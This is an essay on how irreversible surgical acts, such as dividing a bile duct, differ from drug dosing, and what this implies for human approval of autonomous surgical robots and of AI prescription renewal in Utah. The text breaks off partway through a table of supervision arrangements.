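A learned policy has cut living tissue, but it did not choose when to cut. The surgeon placed the instruments, checked that the starting position resembled those in the demonstrations, and pressed a key to tell the policy which phase of the operation it was in. SRT-H's policy does choose its next task, but it operates on an organ that cannot bleed. There appears to be no published experiment, in animals or people, in which a policy both chose its next task and cut living tissue.

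## What makes a surgical act irreversible

Every gallbladder removal that goes well includes at least two irreversible acts. The surgeon cuts the cystic duct and the cystic artery, and nobody can put them back as they were. No harm follows, because a patient without a gallbladder needs neither. The acts to worry about are the mistaken ones, and for those the word "irreversible" is too coarse, because it runs together four properties:

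- whether the surgeon can restore the earlier state, for example by opening a forceps
- whether anyone can repair the damage, and what the repair costs the patient
- whether someone notices the mistake in time
- how long the chance to correct it lasts

An act can do well on one of these and badly on another. Nobody can restore sawn bone, but a surgeon who has cut a knee slightly wrong usually finds out within minutes, when a trial implant doesn't sit properly, and can then cut again or build up the surface. A surgeon could often remove a clip from the wrong duct, but has no reason to while believing that it is on the right one.

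The table rates seven common acts by what happens when they go wrong. The entries for dividing a duct and cutting into a tumour are based on studies discussed below. The others are rough judgments about a typical mistake, and a bad case can be much worse.

| Act and typical mistake | Can the surgeon restore the earlier state? | Can anyone repair the damage? | Does anyone notice in time? | How long does the chance last? |
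|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping too hard | Yes, by letting go, unless the tissue has torn | Usually, with a stitch | Usually, if the tear is in view | Minutes; longer for a hidden tear, at growing risk |
| Retracting in the wrong direction | Yes, by letting go | Usually there is nothing to repair | Often not, if the misleading view looks normal | Until someone cuts on the strength of that view |
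| Clipping the wrong duct | Often, by removing the clip | Usually, though the squeezed duct may scar | Often not | Until the cut, or the end of the operation; after that it takes a new procedure |
| Coagulating (sealing with heat) too close to a duct | No, because heat kills tissue | Partly; the duct may narrow later | Often not, because the narrowing develops slowly | Seconds |
| Dividing the wrong duct | No | Yes, by major surgery with lasting risks | During the operation in 15–30% of cases | Until the blades close; repair stays possible for months |
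| Sawing bone at the wrong angle | No | Usually, by recutting or filling | Usually, at the trial fitting | Until the surgeon fixes the implant in place |
| Cutting into a tumour | No, and loose cancer cells may spread | Sometimes, by removing more tissue | Often only when the pathologist reports | Possibly no time at all |

Retracting tissue can lead to irreversible harm, even though letting go reverses the retraction itself. Retraction determines what the surgeon sees, and a cut based on a misleading view remains after the tissue springs back. A robot that classified each movement separately as safe or unsafe would probably miss this risk.

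### How a surgeon cuts the wrong duct

The most detailed account of bile duct injury is *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries* (Way, Stewart and colleagues, 2003), which analysed 252 major injuries using operation notes, X-rays and, in 22 cases, unedited video. In 61% of the 252 injuries, the surgeon mistook the main bile duct for the cystic duct, cut right through it and removed a piece of it.

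The videos show how this happens. The gallbladder's neck, stuck to the main duct, hides the cystic duct, and traction makes the main duct seem to run straight into the gallbladder. The surgeon starts clearing the tissue around this duct. This ought to expose the error, but it strengthens the illusion because the freed duct now moves with the gallbladder, as a cystic duct would. The surgeon clips and cuts it. Later, while separating the gallbladder from the liver, the surgeon meets the upper part of the same duct, mistakes it for scar tissue or an extra duct, and cuts it again. The surgeon then removes the piece between the two cuts along with the gallbladder. In 27% of these cases, the surgeon also injured the artery to the right side of the liver, often after mistaking it for the cystic artery.

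Way and colleagues attribute 97% of all the injuries to a visual illusion and 3% to poor technique. The 97% depends on a generous definition that includes every case in which the surgeon damaged an unseen duct while believing the instrument was a safe distance away, and some of those could equally be called errors of judgment. The patients had also come to the researchers by referral, so mistakes that surgeons caught and fixed on the spot are probably missing. *Management of Iatrogenic Bile-Duct Injury After Cholecystectomy, 1995–2025* (Piriianu, Toma and colleagues, 2025) puts the share due to misidentification at more than 70%.

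The surgeons in the videos dissected cleanly and caused little bleeding, but they deliberately cut the wrong duct because they had mistaken it for the right one. A robot with steadier instruments than any surgeon would do the same if it misidentified the duct. Way and colleagues suspect that the loss of touch in keyhole surgery contributes most to the illusion, since a surgeon's fingers can feel the shape of a gallbladder through the tissue that covers it. SRT-H works from camera images, so it would also lack this sense of touch.

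The surgeons mostly had the information they needed to recognise the injury, but they tended to use it only when they already had doubts. Sixty-four (25%) recognised the injury during the operation, and only 15 (6%) did so early enough to limit it. The clips were sometimes too short to span the duct, a sign that it was the main duct, which is wider than the cystic duct. On eight videos the upper part of the main duct came into view, and four of the eight surgeons missed it. In 60 of the operations the surgeon had routinely injected dye into the ducts and taken an X-ray. Forty-three of these images showed that something was wrong, but surgeons interpreted only nine of them correctly. Surgeons who took the X-ray because they already suspected an injury found it in 17 of 18 cases.

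Recognition doesn't seem to have improved much since then. According to the 2025 guideline on repairing these injuries from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), surgeons discover 15–30% of them during the operation.

### How often it happens

A fair working figure is about two major bile duct injuries per thousand gallbladder removals. *Diminished Survival in Patients with Bile Leak and Ductal Injury* (2018) counted 1,584 injuries in 711,454 operations in California between 2005 and 2014, or 0.22%. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* (Burns, Connor and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies with 6.5 million operations and 18,259 injuries, or 0.28%, although some of the data go back to 1989, when surgeons were still learning the keyhole method.

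Much of the disagreement between sources comes from what they count. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of September 2026, gives a rate of 0.15–0.36% for major injuries and 0.4–1.5% when lesser injuries and bile leaks are included. The rate also varies with urgency. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports major injuries in 0.1% of planned operations and 0.3% of emergencies. Surgeons in the United States remove about 800,000 gallbladders a year, according to Burns and colleagues, so a rate of 0.2% would mean about 1,600 people injured each year.

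Bile duct injuries have been more common with teleoperated robots than in ordinary keyhole surgery. Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, used the records of 737,908 older Americans who had their gallbladders out in hospital between 2010 and 2021. Injuries that needed surgical reconstruction within a year, the only ones counted, occurred in 0.72% of robotic operations and 0.23% of keyhole ones. Low-risk patients who had robotic surgery were injured more often (0.47%) than high-risk patients who had keyhole surgery (0.33%), which is evidence against the argument, made by defenders of the robots, that their injury rate is higher because surgeons save them for harder cases.

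This is an observational study, and robotic operations made up less than 4% of the total. Mullens and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that many of those surgeons may still have been learning to use the robot. The robots made no decisions, so the result is not direct evidence about whether a machine can identify a duct. It does affect the choice of comparison, because an autonomous robot could cause fewer injuries than surgeons at a console and still cause twice as many as surgeons with hand-held instruments.

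### What repair can and cannot restore

If a piece of the main bile duct is missing, a surgeon can seldom sew the two ends back together. The usual repair is a hepaticojejunostomy, in which the surgeon divides the small intestine, brings one end up to the liver, and stitches it to the stump of the duct. Bile then drains directly into the intestine through this new connection.

Specialists disagree about when to do this. The SAGES panel suggests waiting more than six weeks but admits the evidence is weak. Piriianu and colleagues, who reviewed 28 studies with over 18,000 patients, found fewer complications both when surgeons operated within two weeks and when they waited more than six, provided they had first controlled any infection. Specialists disagree much less about who should operate. In one audit that Piriianu and colleagues cite, specialists succeeded at the first attempt in 61% of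 cases and other surgeons in 34%.

Piriianu and colleagues give pooled success rates for the operation that are higher than that, 83.5% in one passage and 87.9% in another, where success means that the new connection stays open and needs no further treatment. The connection narrows in about 9% of patients. Scarring can take years to close a duct, so short studies miss some of the failures. *Bile duct injury after cholecystectomy*, a report from a specialist centre, has a median follow-up of almost nine years for 111 patients whose ducts were repaired. An estimated 84% of the repairs were still working without further treatment at ten years. Seventeen patients (15%) developed a narrowing. In most cases, doctors treated it by passing a thin drain through the skin and liver into the duct, swapping it for a wider one every two or three months, and leaving the widest in place for at least six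 months.

Some patients do much worse. If a narrowed duct keeps bile in the liver for long enough, the liver scars. *Liver transplantation for the treatment of iatrogenic bile duct injury* puts the risk of cirrhosis at 7–25% of patients with a narrowing, depending on how tight it is and how long it lasts, and a few of them eventually need a liver transplant. The narrowing may also appear very late. Sah and Bhandari (2020), in *Iatrogenic bile duct injury during cholecystectomy presenting after 11 years*, describe a 55-year-old woman whose injury went undiagnosed until a bile duct infection brought her to hospital 11 years after her operation. SAGES recommends at least ten years of follow-up after a repair.

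In the Californian records, 7.2% of patients with a bile duct injury died within a year, against 1.3% of patients without one. The injury itself explains only part of that gap, probably because sicker patients have harder operations. After statistical adjustment, the odds of death were about twice as high for patients with an injury. Most patients recover a working bile duct, but repair requires another major operation and years of check-ups, and it never restores the original anatomy.

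### A cut into a tumour

A surgeon who has cut through the main bile duct could in principle see the cut, because the duct has an open end and may be leaking bile. A cut into a tumour may not be visible. When surgeons remove part of a kidney, they try to take the tumour out inside a thin layer of healthy tissue, and deep in the kidney that layer hides the tumour from view. Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues built a robot to remove artificial kidney tumours. In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), they point out that a cut into the tumour often goes undetected until a pathologist examines the specimen hours or days later. By then the surgeon has closed the wound, and cancer cells may have spilled or stayed behind.

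Such cuts are also more common than bile duct injuries. Kilmer and colleagues cite a rate of 5.5% for tumour at the surface of the specimen after partial kidney removal, around 25 times the rate of bile duct injury in California. The harm per case is less certain, because tumour at the surface raises the risk of the cancer returning but doesn't make it inevitable.

For a robot, the bigger difference between a poor approach and a bad cut is whether the error shows in the camera images. SRT-H recovers from a poor approach because the images start to resemble the staged mistakes in its training. A cut two millimetres too close to a tumour may look the same as a good one, so a policy of this kind would not correct it, and a person watching the screen would have no reason to press stop. Preventing such a cut depends on knowing where the tumour is before the blade moves.

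### Why an irreversible act calls for more certainty

Most people would accept that a surgeon should be surer before cutting a duct than before moving a camera. The reason is that an irreversible choice removes the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the value of keeping that chance option value, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considered whether to develop a wild area when its future value is uncertain. Claude Henry showed it in the same year for irreversible investments.

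Applied to the cystic duct, the argument goes like this:

1. When the surgeon is ready to cut, there is some chance that the tube is the main bile duct.
2. The surgeon can learn more before cutting, for instance by dissecting further, at some cost in time and risk.
3. What the surgeon learns might change the decision.
4. After the cut, the same knowledge can no longer save the duct.
5. So the surgeon should cut only when further looking would cost more than it is likely to save. For an act that is easy to undo, that point comes much sooner.

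Some invented numbers show how much sooner. Suppose that further dissection costs 5 units, counting the extra time under anaesthetic and the small risks of the dissection itself, and lowers the chance of misidentification from 1% to 0.2%. If an injury costs 1,000 units, the expected saving is

(0.01 − 0.002) × 1,000 = 8

which is more than 5, so the surgeon should dissect further. If the surgeon could undo the error for 50 units, the saving would be

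(0.01 − 0.002) × 50 = 0.4

and further dissection would be a waste. Put another way, an extra look that costs 5 units has to lower the risk by half a percentage point to be worthwhile when an error costs 1,000, and by ten points when it costs 50. With a starting risk of only 1%, a fall of ten points is impossible, so the surgeon should simply go ahead.

The second calculation holds only if somebody notices the error. Let q be the chance of noticing it early enough that the loss is only 50, and suppose that the loss is otherwise the full 1,000. The average loss from an error is then 50q + 1,000(1 − q), and further dissection is worthwhile whenever q is below about 39%. Surgeons noticed early enough to limit the injury in 6% of the cases that Way and colleagues studied. At that rate, further dissection saves about 7.5 units, almost as much as if nobody could undo the error. A clip on the wrong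 duct therefore deserves nearly the same caution as a cut, even though the clip can be removed.

### Does only the size of the loss matter?

A sceptic can object that the calculation uses the figures 1,000 and 50 but doesn't take into account whether an error is irreversible. A fully reversible error would give the same answer as a permanent injury of the same size if reversing it meant a loss of 1,000 units. On this view, surgeons should be careful about mistakes that cause large losses, whether or not they are permanent.

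A robot removing a gallbladder can cut the duct now, never cut it, or dissect further before cutting. Suppose the removal is worth 100 units to the patient. Cutting now yields 90, after subtracting an expected loss of 10, and never cutting yields nothing. A robot that compared only these two choices would cut now, but dissecting further and then cutting yields 93, after subtracting 5 for the extra dissection and 2 for the remaining expected loss. Dissecting further is better because in eight patients per thousand it reveals that the duct is the main bile duct while it is still whole. Discovering this after the cut would be too late to prevent the harm. If the robot were certain to discover any error afterwards and could undo the cut with a loss of only 50 units, it would do best to cut at once, since the expected loss would be half a unit.

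Permanence matters because it determines whether later information is still useful. A sceptic can reply that a full calculation, including every later choice, already accounts for this, so irreversible acts need no extra penalty. That seems right, since a penalty would count the same loss twice. In practice, though, nobody knows that the risk is 1%. If a robot underestimates the risk of an act it can undo, the errors show up and people can correct the estimate with little harm done. With a cut, patients suffer lasting harm before each correction is made. That is a good reason to demand a margin of safety in the estimate itself.

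The third premise, that looking further might change the decision, is the weakest. In the videos, further dissection made the main duct look more like the cystic duct. For a surgeon already under the illusion, the extra 5 units might not reduce the risk at all. Waiting has value only if it brings information that the original mistake doesn't distort, and if whoever receives it is prepared to change the decision.

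### Machines that estimate what they can undo

Some computer scientists have tried to make machines estimate reversibility for themselves. Their work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards by trial and error. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a method that penalises actions leading to states from which the machine can't get back. When it gets stuck, it calls a person, who resets the scene and marks where the trouble began. *Learning to Undo* (2025) presents a running estimate, Φ, of the chance that the machine will return to its earlier state within K moves of a given action. After each attempt, the program updates the estimate:

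Φ ← (1 − α)Φ + αy

Here y is 1 if the machine returned to the earlier state in time and 0 if it didn't, and α is a small number that controls how fast the estimate changes. Φ therefore accounts for whether the machine can restore that state and how long it has to do so, but not for what a repair would require or how likely anyone is to notice that one is needed.

The larger obstacle for surgery is that the machine discovers an irreversible action by taking it and failing to return to the earlier state. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) compares several such methods, including the one from *Learning to Undo*, on tasks with traps that become harder to escape. As the difficulty increased, all the methods that had to learn without resets ended up in the traps, while ordinary methods kept learning because they were returned to the start after each attempt. No surgical robot seems to use any of these methods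 yet, and because a patient can't be reset, one that did would have to learn in simulation or on dead tissue.

### Steps with no safe place to stop

Stopping when in doubt is often the right rule for a robot. Before the first clip, a gallbladder operation can usually pause for several minutes with the duct exposed while someone takes another look. But the argument from option value holds only while waiting keeps the choices open, and in some parts of an operation delay removes them.

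Bleeding is the plainest case. Suppose that the extra dissection takes four minutes and that an artery is leaking, which adds 1 unit of harm per minute. Waiting now causes 9 units of harm in all and prevents 8, so the surgeon should stop looking and deal with the artery. But acting in haste is also dangerous. *Impact of Comorbidity and Prescription Drugs on Haemorrhage in Cholecystectomy* reports bile duct injuries, counted broadly to include leaks, in 5.4% of patients who bled during the operation, compared with 1.6% of all patients. Part of this must be because difficult operations produce both problems. But Way and colleagues also describe surgeons who damaged the side of the main duct with clips and heat while trying to stop a bleed. A robot that meets a bleed can therefore do lasting harm either by pausing or by clipping blindly.

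Before cutting out a kidney tumour, surgeons often clamp the artery to the kidney to limit bleeding, which leaves the whole organ without blood. The longer this lasts, the more kidney function the patient stands to lose. Another ultrasound scan might show how close the blade is to the tumour, but Kilmer and colleagues note that it would mean changing instruments and leaving the kidney without blood for longer, and that air in the fresh cuts blocks the ultrasound anyway. Surgeons therefore scan beforehand and then rely on memory and judgment. Being surer about the tumour means losing kidney tissue, and neither that tissue nor the function lost during clamping can be restored.

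The effect of stopping the robot also depends on whether its instruments freeze or release, and on what they are doing at the time. If forceps are holding a torn vessel shut, freezing them keeps the bleeding under control, while opening them as a safety measure would restart it. If the arm that holds the gallbladder aside lets go, the camera loses its view of the ducts. If scissors are half closed on a duct, either freezing or opening them leaves a partial cut that may leak bile.

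Surgeons already arrange operations so that most dangerous acts begin and end at points where it is safe to pause. For example, they clip a duct on both sides before cutting it, so that if the clips are placed correctly, they can safely pause before or after the cut. Getting from one safe point to the next may take only a second or two, as when scissors close, or much longer, as when a kidney is clamped. A robot that is unsure whether to proceed should stop before it leaves a safe point. By then it should also have at hand everything it needs to reach the next one, even if something goes wrong on the way. SRT-H doesn't meet that condition, because an artery cut by mistake would bleed while a person swapped the scissors for the clip applier and loaded a clip.

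## How cutting differs from giving a drug

Machines already make some decisions about drugs without asking anyone each time. An insulin pump can change its user's dose every few minutes through the night while the user sleeps. People who accept this may still refuse to let a robot cut a duct without approval, and their reasoning probably runs like this:

1. A doctor can give a drug in small amounts.
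2. The doctor can measure the effect of each amount before giving more.
3. If the effect is too strong, the doctor can stop, and the body will remove the drug.
4. For some drugs, the doctor can also give an antidote.
5. A surgeon who has divided a duct can do none of these things.
6. So a machine needs more supervision to cut than to give a drug.

The argument is right about the duct. But the first four premises fit some drugs very well and others hardly at all.

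### Small doses and half-lives

Titration means giving a drug in small amounts and adjusting the dose to the effect. An anaesthetist who sedates a frail patient with propofol, a common anaesthetic, injects a little, waits for the eyelids to droop, and then decides whether to inject more. The anaesthetist doesn't have to know the right dose in advance, because they can judge it from the patient's response.

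Titration is safer when the drug disappears quickly. The body removes many drugs at a rate proportional to the amount present, so the concentration in the blood halves over a fixed period, the half-life:

C(t) = C₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)

Here C₀ is the concentration when the doctor stops giving the drug, t is the time since then, and h is the half-life. With a half-life of 10 minutes, half the drug remains after 10 minutes, a quarter after 20 and an eighth after 30. Amiodarone, which treats irregular heart rhythms, has a half-life of around 50 days. Thirty minutes after the last dose, more than 99.9% of it remains, so stopping the drug has very little effect that day. The formula is a simplification. During a long infusion, propofol soaks into fat and muscle. It seeps back into the blood after the pump stops, so the concentration falls more slowly than after a single injection.

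The problem with the third premise is that harm need not fall as the drug's concentration falls. Suppose a patient receives four times the concentration of propofol that stops breathing, and the half-life is 10 minutes. Breathing can return only after two half-lives, or 20 minutes, but a brain without oxygen starts to suffer permanent damage after about five minutes. The patient survives because an anaesthetist pushes air into the lungs for those 20 minutes. A patient can safely recover from such an overdose only if someone with the equipment and skill to do this is present.

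After a paracetamol overdose, liver damage continues to develop as the body clears the drug. The half-life is normally two or three hours, but serious damage typically shows two to four days after the overdose, when most of the drug has gone. The antidote is effective, but works best within about eight hours, when the patient may still feel well. This also undermines the second premise, because the doctor can't adjust a dose to an effect that hasn't appeared yet.

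### What antidotes undo

Three antidotes that anaesthetists keep at hand show how much the fourth premise can support.

Naloxone reverses opioids such as morphine and heroin by pushing them off the receptors through which they slow breathing. It works within a minute or two when injected into a vein. But its half-life is only about an hour, while that of methadone, a long-acting opioid, is roughly a day. Three hours after a single dose of naloxone, an eighth of it remains, compared with about 92% of the methadone, so someone has to stay with the patient and watch in case breathing stops again.

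Flumazenil does the same for benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives, and also wears off too soon. It can trigger seizures in people who have taken these sedatives for a long time, so doctors use it sparingly.

Sugammadex comes closest to undoing a drug's effect on demand. Anaesthetists paralyse patients with rocuronium to keep them still during surgery, and sugammadex inactivates the rocuronium by surrounding its molecules. A large enough dose can restore muscle strength within about three minutes, even from deep paralysis. But it works only on rocuronium and closely related drugs, and it doesn't wake a patient who is too heavily sedated to breathe. Rarely, it causes a severe allergic reaction.

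All three counteract the drug but do not repair tissue it has already harmed. A patient given naloxone after ten minutes without oxygen may breathe again and still have permanent brain damage. Giving an antidote in time is like removing a clip from the wrong duct before anyone cuts it, and depends just as much on someone noticing the problem.

### Machines that adjust a dose

"Physiologic closed-loop" devices, which measure something in the patient's body and adjust treatment in response, make the fullest use of titration. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives American manufacturers nonbinding recommendations for these devices. The FDA still listed the document as final in February 2026 and has added a notice directing manufacturers to its newer rules on quality management.

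Such a device has a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator, which is the part that delivers the treatment. For anaesthesia, electrodes on the forehead record the brain's electrical activity, and software turns the recording into a number from 0 (no activity) to 100 (wide awake). The control algorithm compares the number with a target and adjusts a pump that delivers propofol. A very simple version would be

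new rate = old rate + k × (reading − target)

where k determines how strongly the pump reacts. With a target of 50 and k set at 0.2 millilitres per hour for each point, a reading of 60 raises the rate by 2 millilitres per hour. If that proves too much, later readings drop below 50 and the same formula lowers the rate again. Real controllers also estimate how the drug spreads through the body, but they depend on the same cycle, in which each dose produces the information that corrects the next.

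Automated insulin delivery works in much the same way, with a glucose sensor under the skin and a small pump. Insulin from a pump takes an hour or more to reach its full effect, so a controller that used only the latest glucose reading would keep adding insulin and cause dangerously low blood glucose. It must also account for insulin already delivered that has yet to take full effect. For this purpose, the FDA suggests that manufacturers consider limits on the rate of delivery, how fast that rate can change, and the total, including whatever "the body has not yet responded to". A simpler limit applies to machines that mix oxygen with anaesthetic gas, which should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, the proportion in ordinary air.

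Trials of closed-loop drug delivery are encouraging. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) compared a closed-loop system with an ordinary pump and glucose sensor in 168 people. The closed-loop group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, a gain of more than two hours a day, while the other group's stayed at 59%. Nobody in either group had severely low blood glucose, but one person using the closed loop developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin. *Titration of Propofol for Anesthetic Induction and Maintenance Guided by the Bispectral Index* (Liu, Chazot and colleagues, 2006) tested a closed loop for anaesthesia in a trial of 164 patients. The closed loop kept the bispectral index, a measure of brain activity, between 40 and 60 for 89% of the time, against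 70% when anaesthetists adjusted the drug by hand.

Both trials mainly measured how well the device kept a reading steady, and they were too small to show whether it prevents or causes rare disasters. The reading may also be a stand-in for what doctors care about. The FDA notes that an electrosurgical instrument can disturb the brain reading that an anaesthesia device relies on.

When something fails, the device switches to a fallback mode. If a sensor comes loose, for example, the pump might continue at a preset rate while it alerts a person. The FDA asks manufacturers to allow for the time this person needs to react and to make sure the device reports how much drug the patient has received. It is often reasonable to leave a steady drip running for a few minutes, but a robot whose scissors have half closed on a duct has no comparable fallback.

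The FDA also warns that a device can hide a problem by compensating for it. If a patient is slowly bleeding and a pump keeps raising the dose of a drug that supports blood pressure, the pressure stays normal and its alarm does not sound. Without the pump, the pressure would have fallen and a nurse would have noticed. The FDA therefore recommends displaying the past and present dose as well as the pressure. It lists related hazards, such as "automation bias", in which people trust a machine without checking it, and the loss of skills that people no longer practise.

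The guidance is less helpful for systems that use machine learning. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe how they trained any machine-learning component and on which patients' data, but leaves the test plan to individual discussions with the agency.

SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, corrects its approach to a duct through a similar cycle, but the cycle ends when the scissors close.

### Drugs that allow no second try

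Some drugs break the cycle as a cut does. Alteplase, which dissolves the blood clot causing a stroke, can also make a damaged vessel in the brain bleed, and the bleeding doesn't stop when the drug is gone. By the third premise, it would wrongly count as one of the safest drugs in the hospital, because its half-life in the blood is about five minutes and by the formula only 1/64 of it should remain after half an hour. *Tissue Plasminogen Activator for Acute Ischemic Stroke* (1995), the trial that established the treatment, reported brain haemorrhage with symptoms within 36 hours in 6.4% of treated patients, compared with 0.6% of those on placebo. Doctors give a tenth of the dose at once and the rest over an hour, so they can stop partway, but the sign that they should stop is usually the haemorrhage itself. They use the drug anyway because patients who receive it are, on average, less disabled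 three months later.

Whether a dosing error can be corrected may depend on how the drug is given, as with potassium. Patients with low potassium receive it through a slow drip, and the doctor checks their blood and adjusts the rate. A concentrated dose injected quickly into a vein can stop the heart before anyone has time to test the blood. Calcium can protect the heart against potassium, but only if blood is still flowing to carry it there.

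The drug error most like bile duct injury involves vincristine, a cancer drug that doctors give into a vein. Some patients also receive a different cancer drug into the fluid around the spinal cord. If someone injects vincristine there by mistake, it destroys nerve tissue over the following days and usually kills the patient. The dose may be correct and the injection skilful. The only error is about where the drug is going, as with a surgeon who neatly clips and cuts the main bile duct. Hospitals have reduced the risk without relying on anyone to recognise the mistake. They supply vincristine in a small infusion bag instead of a syringe, since nobody would connect a bag to a spinal needle out of habit.

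### Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewal

Utah is testing software that makes a different kind of drug decision, one that can remain in effect for weeks before anyone looks at it again. The software, made by the company Doctronic, has handled requests to renew prescriptions since January 2026. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in JAMA Health Forum, reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

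The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of the current medicine. The software checks this against a prescription database and asks about side effects, other drugs, recent illness and laboratory tests. It then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Under the contract, which the parties signed in October 2025 and which the state published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors' checks become lighter in three phases:

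- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) described a stricter rule, under which doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The original contract contains no such rule, but the state has since adopted one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, only after 250 prescriptions and with the office's approval. This is a clear improvement, since 250 sound decisions about blood pressure tablets are weak evidence that the AI will handle antidepressants well.

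Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor accepted it raises the figure to 97%. This method favours the software, because the second review could only increase the figure. No second doctor seems to have checked the 91% for mistakes. Doctors considered the software overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them.

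The reviewing doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. After about three months, the state said in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incident and that the reported disagreements between the software and doctors carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. But outside testers who tried to mislead the software found weaknesses.

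In April, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the programme. The state pointed out in its reply that a doctor still reviewed every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). That was still true in August, seven months after the programme started. The figures therefore measure how often doctors agree with the software while they check it. There is no evidence yet about renewals that nobody checks beforehand.

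Most wrong renewals would be easy to correct. If a doctor reviewing last week's decisions finds that a patient on blood pressure tablets needs a kidney test, someone can phone the patient. But the list also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots. A wrong renewal could contribute to a fatal bleed, and a patient who runs out because the software refused a renewal could have a stroke. The state has removed flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. As a general principle, the office says it becomes more reluctant to allow a test as the possible damage from a mistake becomes greater and harder to reverse.

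Utah's later agreements set numerical targets. The office requires Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, to reach more than 98% agreement with doctors over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Nolla Health, one of three companies whose pilots the state announced in October 2026, may write new prescriptions for acne creams. These pilots also begin under a clinician's review, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). In Nolla's first stage, two independent doctors must approve each prescription, and after a severe adverse event, every case goes back to doctors for approval.

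### Could staged release work for cutting?

Some of the approach used for drugs could apply to surgical robots. A robot could propose each cut, a surgeon could approve or reject it, and a regulator could count how often they agree. The rule about drug groups would translate well if cases were counted separately by the condition of the gallbladder, so that 250 successes on thin, clean gallbladders would not allow the robot to operate without approval on badly inflamed ones. It would also make sense to return automatically to requiring approval for every cut after a serious injury.

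The parallel fails in the second phase. If a doctor reviews a renewal a few days late, the patient has taken a few tablets, and the doctor can still protect that patient by cancelling the rest. If a surgeon reviews a cut even a minute late, the review can protect only later patients. Moving review from before the act to afterwards therefore weakens the safeguard for a prescription, but when the cystic duct is cut, it removes the safeguard for the patient on the table unless a supervisor happens to intervene in time.

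The targets would also have to be much higher. More than 99% agreement still allows almost ten disagreements per thousand, and surgeons cause about two major bile duct injuries per thousand operations. Not every disagreement would mean an injury, since the robot might only propose placing a clip a few millimetres from where the surgeon would. But if half of them were attempts to clip or cut the wrong duct, a robot that passed Legion's test could injure more than twice as many patients as surgeons do. The robot and the surgeon may also agree and both be wrong, because the same visual illusion can mislead both.

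### Acts that allow a small trial

The important distinction in comparing drugs with surgery is whether an act can be tried on a small scale first. For a trial to be useful, the act must be divisible into portions small enough to do little harm, and a clear signal must arrive before the next portion. The table sorts some drugs and surgical acts by these criteria, assuming ordinary hospital care.

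| Act | Can someone do a little at a time? | Does a useful signal come in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Propofol by pump | Yes | Yes, within minutes |
| Insulin by pump | Yes | Yes, if the controller allows for the delay |
| Potassium by slow drip | Yes | Yes, from blood tests |
| Potassium by fast injection | No | No |
| Alteplase for a stroke | Partly | Often not; the signal may be the haemorrhage |
| Vincristine into the spine by mistake | No | No |
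| Pulling tissue aside | Yes | Usually, though the view may mislead |
| Milling bone in thin layers | Yes, but only by removing more | Yes, if someone measures between passes |
| Placing a stitch | Yes; the surgeon can take it out | Usually |
| Dividing a duct | No | No |

A rule that let machines give any drug without human approval, but take no surgical step without it, would therefore be too lax in some cases and too strict in others. It would allow a fast injection of potassium but require approval to move a retractor.

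When surgeons can't try out an irreversible cut on a small scale, they sometimes use a reversible step to check that it's the right cut. Before removing one lobe of a lung, they often clamp the airway they think leads to it and ask the anaesthetist to inflate the lung. If the rest of the lung fills with air, they have the right airway and can cut it. Otherwise, they take the clamp off.

A clip on the cystic duct can't serve the same purpose, even though a surgeon can often remove it, because it doesn't show whether the right duct was clipped. If the clip is on the main bile duct instead, the liver goes on making bile and nothing visible changes for the rest of the operation. The patient turns yellow days later. A robot that clipped a duct, waited a minute and detected nothing wrong would have almost no evidence from the clip about which duct it was, so it would need evidence from another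 source before cutting.

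## What a surgeon's approval of each step achieves

A surgeon who inspects the duct and the robot's plan before the robot acts could supply that evidence. Surgeons already approve plans for bone mills and prostate waterjets. A robot operating "under supervision" may lack this safeguard, though many people assume it has it, because supervision can mean anything from studying a plan for ten minutes to standing near a stop button.

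### Five ways to involve the surgeon

The table compares five arrangements for a robot that removes gallbladders.

| Arrangement | What the surgeon does | What the surgeon must know | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the whole plan | Consents once, before the operation | How the anatomy will look after dissection | As long as needed |
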